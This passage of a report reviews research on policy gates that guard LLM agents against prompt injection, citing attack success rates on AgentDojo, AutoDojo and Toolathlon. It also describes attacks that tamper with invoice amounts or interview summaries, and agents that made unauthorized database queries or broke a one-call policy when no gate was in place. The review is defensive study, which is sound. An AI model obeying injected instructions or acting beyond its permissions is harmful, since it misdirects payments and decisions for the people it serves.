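Some newer models resist AgentDojo's standard attack without any gate. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on 20 banking attacks each, and none of the attacks succeeded. A gate with a strict list of approved recipients therefore had no successful attacks to prevent, and it cut completed tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The distributor would have the same problem whenever it took on a new supplier.

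Stronger attacks still work on some recent models. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026), attacks on the agent's planning stage succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 50.7% of runs. Enforcement reduced the combined success rate for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku to 2.5%, but reduced Grok-4's only from 76.8% to 47.3%.

*AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks automatically, found that they succeeded more often when the user's request left more decisions to the agent, so "pay whatever is due" is probably a riskier instruction than "pay invoice 4471". On the banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time for fully specified requests and 66.7% of the time for the most open-ended ones.

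Tiffany and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls the agent, so their test doesn't depend on a particular attack. They ask whether Sapien's policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks.

They also tested Sapien on Toolathlon, a set of 108 longer tasks across 32 applications such as GitHub and Google Workspace, which is closer to office work. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out only 64.6% of the attacks, compared with 32.4% for a plain list of permitted tools. These attacks were harder to rule out because they used the same tools and data as the user's task. In one, the user wanted a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wanted a rejected candidate to appear as a "strong hire". An attacker who changed the amount of a genuine invoice would pose the same difficulty for the distributor.

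### How little resembles the distributor's rules

Sapien and Progent generate their policies from the user's request, so their results don't show how well a gate enforces a company's own documents. Yu and colleagues started from written policies, but they wrote the ones for AgentDojo themselves. They also revised the banking policy before the main tests because its first version required a separate confirmation that the benchmark's users couldn't give. The revision removed an obstacle to legitimate work, but a real company might have kept the requirement.

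Parts of a benchmark's own policy may go unenforced. Both τ²-bench policies allow only one tool call at a time, but FORGE's rules didn't include this requirement. The benchmark doesn't score it either, so violations didn't affect the published success rates. The airline agents made several calls at once in 34.5% of their tool-using turns without the gate and 34.0% with it.

In one test, Palumbo and colleagues enforced a policy similar to an approval rule on MALADE, a group of agents that assess the effects of drugs. An agent needed a supervisor's approval before it could query a US government database of drug labels. Without this approval gate, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 runs. With it, they made none, all 15 answers were still correct, and the average run took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4. But the gate's error message instructed agents to keep requesting approval until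 they received it, so the test shows that a gate can enforce the order of steps, not that an approver would stop a bad request.

The earlier test of support agents with a $500 refund limit covered a single threshold, and Jing's experiment separated roles on one computer. No gate in these experiments added up related purchases, excluded a manager who had changed a supplier's record, or checked a payment against a sanctions list.
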